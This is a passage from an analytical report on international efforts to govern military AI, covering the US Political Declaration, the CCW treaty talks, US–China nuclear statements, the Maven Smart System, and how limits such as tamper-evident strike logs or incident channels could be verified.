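The State Department's explanation of the declaration includes decision-support systems, so these promises apply to MSS. They cover most of what an outsider would want to know about the system, such as whether anyone tests each new model for the task it will perform. But no endorsing state has to report its results, and nobody has the power to inspect them, so the other endorsers would not necessarily know how fully the United States complies.

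The declaration's current status is uncertain. As far as is known, the United States has not publicly withdrawn from it. But the Trump administration voted against a UN discussion of the same subject and declined to sign at A Coruña, which gives other governments little reason to think the declaration is still a priority. The Pentagon's own ethical principles, which resemble the declaration, remain in place.

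### What the main parties want

The United States has changed its votes more than its position on binding rules. Under President Biden, it also opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons, preferring voluntary commitments. It joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea in proposing draft articles based on the existing law of war. These contained both prohibitions and regulations, so the United States accepted the two-tier approach as long as it created no major new duties.

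Since 2025 the United States has also opposed some voluntary work that it used to support. It has stayed in the talks, though, and didn't block the September text or the November mandate, both of which needed its consent. Washington's position may be that it will discuss limits on autonomous weapons in a forum where it has a veto, but will resist wider supervision of military AI.

Russia argues that existing law makes a new treaty unnecessary. It has opposed the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons from the start, and it delayed the proceedings at the November conference more than any other country.

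China has said it could support binding rules, but its definition would make them narrow. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. Unacceptable weapons are lethal, have no human control at any point in their operation, cannot be stopped, have indiscriminate effects and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon seems to need all five features to count as unacceptable, in which case an army could make any weapon acceptable by adding an off switch. China abstained on the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons.

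The treaty's supporters think the delay is dangerous. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity in November but said "the imperative to act remains". A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

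### Nuclear weapons and the US–China talks

The most specific understanding between Washington and Beijing concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The statement is a political commitment between two leaders. It does not provide for inspections or define human control.

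A year later the General Assembly passed a broader resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the opponents, so it must have abstained.

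The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. But the resolution covers entire command systems, including early-warning satellites and radars as well as the order to fire, so the votes on it don't show that the nuclear powers want machines to launch missiles.

Suppose an AI system mistakes a space rocket's exhaust for an incoming missile, and a president with eight minutes to decide orders a strike in response. Because a human made the decision, the strike would be consistent with a narrow reading of the 2024 statement. To prevent such a strike, states would also have to limit how AI interprets warning data, or require a second source that doesn't depend on the same model. MSS raises the same problem with conventional weapons.

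In September 2026, after a meeting between Trump and Xi, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, and the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither announcement limited targeting software. A further exchange was due by November, but no results are publicly known. The incident channel could be valuable without any wider agreement, provided that military officers on both sides can use it quickly. If it only connected foreign ministries during office hours, it would be of little help when a drone had just crossed a border.

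### Fielding and negotiation side by side

Project Maven and the CCW's expert group both started work in 2017. Since then, the Pentagon has moved from using AI to analyse drone video to using the Maven Smart System (MSS) in a large war, while the expert group has agreed on a text and received a mandate to develop an instrument over the next two years.

| Period | Fielding by the United States | International talks |
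|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Project Maven begins | The CCW expert group first meets |
| 2023 | Part of Maven becomes a program of record | First REAIM summit; Political Declaration; the expert group's new mandate |
| 2024 | First MSS contract, for five combatant commands | Seoul summit; Biden and Xi's nuclear statement |
| 2025 | The contract's ceiling rises to nearly $1.3 billion | The United States votes against three UN resolutions on AI and autonomous weapons |
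| January–March 2026 | "AI-first" strategy; use of MSS against Iran; order to make MSS a program of record | The United States and China decline to sign at A Coruña |
| June–November 2026 | MSS passes 100,000 users; the Marine Corps opens it to all commands | First UN exchange on military AI; agreed expert text; two-year CCW mandate |
| 2028 | The MSS contract has about a year left to run | The CCW instrument is due |

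A treaty normally takes longer to write than software, and this one was never meant to cover MSS. But if negotiators decided in 2028 to include decision support, military officers in the negotiating countries could already have used such software for several years, and many would never have planned a campaign without it.

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, found that efforts to govern military AI grew in breadth and depth during 2025. But the number of meetings is a poor measure of restraint, because none of those in the table has stopped the United States from fielding a system.

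### Whether rapid deployment undermines restraint

Supporters of a treaty warn that the longer armies use a technology, the harder it becomes to limit. This could happen in three ways.

How militaries use these systems can set the standard for what is normal. Customary law follows what states generally do, and treaty negotiators tend to allow weapons that armies already have. The Pentagon exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review, and even the ICRC's proposal would allow autonomous weapons that defend against objects such as missiles. If thousands of officers spend several years approving targets after a minute's review each, that may start to look like reasonable care.

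But widespread use has not always prevented a ban. Armies had laid tens of millions of anti-personnel mines before 1997, and most countries gave them up anyway, partly because the harm had become visible. In 2025, several European countries moved to leave the mine ban because they feared Russia. This history suggests that whether countries give up a weapon depends on its military value and the threats they think they face at least as much as on how early talks begin.

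Dependence is a more convincing problem for MSS. Once a headquarters has cut its targeting staff and connected its other systems to one platform, going back would take money, training and time, and even a modest rule could look like a threat to operations. Dependence makes a ban on the software much less likely, but it need not prevent rules on how officers use it. Requiring a second source for each target, or a record of what the reviewer opened, would slow a command but let it keep the platform.

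The third possibility is that American deployment pushes rivals to deploy faster. Campaigners quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* see US and Russian programmes as evidence that countries are already competing for military advantage. Hegseth's strategy, which presents AI as a race, supports their reading of American motives. It is much harder to show that Chinese or Russian programmes would slow down if the United States did. The war in Ukraine gives Russia its own urgent reason to deploy, and China was modernising its forces long before MSS.

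The law of war already applies whatever software an officer uses, and one argument against new limits is that this is enough. But the law doesn't require militaries to measure error rates or keep specific records. The investigation of the Minab strike remained unpublished for months even though nobody disputed that the law applied. New rules could therefore be useful without changing what counts as a lawful target.

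Another objection is that rivals would sign and cheat, leaving the honest countries weaker. This is a serious concern when an agreement requires giving up a capability. If only one side's air defences had to wait for a person to approve each shot, that side might lose ships to missiles that arrived in seconds. The objection is far weaker for safeguards that help their owner. An army that tests its launcher model in snow benefits from knowing the result even if its enemy never tests anything.

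Drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts, but not yet on a wide scale, according to activists cited by Africanews. An agreement in 2028 could still come before these weapons are in general use in many armies. Decision-support systems would already be in general use by then, so negotiators would be changing established practice instead of preventing it.

### Which limits anyone could check

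Limits on autonomous weapons would be much harder to verify than Cold War limits on missiles, whose silos the United States and the Soviet Union could count from satellites. A software update can allow a drone that once needed an operator's approval to attack without it, with no visible change to the drone. Even an inspector who read all the code could not be sure it would stay the same afterward. Governments would also be reluctant to show the code to an enemy who could use it to find weaknesses.

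This is a strong argument against relying on a treaty that says only "a person must approve every attack", but a weaker one against limits in general, because some leave more evidence than others.

| Limit | What another country could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every attack | Very little, unless it captures a weapon or its records | Whether anyone made a real decision |
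| Autonomous weapons stay within a set area and time | Wreckage, video and the pattern of attacks | How a weapon would behave in its next use |
| A common test standard | Published methods and results; tests with observers | Whether forces use the version that passed |
| Protected logs of strikes | Whether someone changed a record afterwards | False entries, or events nobody recorded |
| An incident channel | Whether someone answers, and how soon | Whether the answer is true |
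| No AI control over nuclear use | Laws, public doctrine and official explanations | The software inside the command system |

A military could keep its logs secret and still be able to prove to investigators later that nobody had edited them. A computer can calculate a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from a set of records. Changing even one character in the records produces a different code, and nobody can work out the records from the code. A military could send a neutral body such a code every evening. If a dispute arose months later over a strike on a school, the military could show investigators that day's records, and they would recalculate the code and check that it matched the one sent that evening.

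The method wouldn't reveal an entry that was false when it was made, and a government could still refuse to open the records. But a refusal would be public, and harder to explain if the government had agreed to the procedure in advance. Investigators could add the same kind of code for each software version to help establish whether the model in use on the day was the one that had passed a test.

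Test standards would work best among allies at first. Some NATO members already use MSS, and a country that buys or relies on it has a practical reason to know how often it is wrong. Allies could share a set of test images, repeat one another's tests and make access to the results a condition of joint operations. This would neither require Russia's consent nor restrain Russia, but it would give the countries that do most of their planning on the platform a way to check the promises in the Political Declaration.

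Incident channels need a little cooperation from a rival, but much less than inspections do. The US and Soviet navies agreed in 1972 on rules for avoiding dangerous encounters at sea and met regularly to discuss violations. Each side could see how the other's ships behaved. An AI channel could cover similar events, such as a drone that loses its link and enters another country's airspace, and regular practice calls would show whether the channel worked. But a government may not answer in a real incident. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

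An exclusion for nuclear weapons would be the hardest of these limits to inspect, because states guard their nuclear command systems more closely than almost anything else. It may also need the least inspection, because no leader benefits from a machine that might start a nuclear war by mistake. That gives the United States and China a reason to honour the 2024 statement even if neither trusts the other. They could make the statement more precise by listing the tasks they do not give to AI, from interpreting a warning to sending a launch order, and by telling each other when those rules change.
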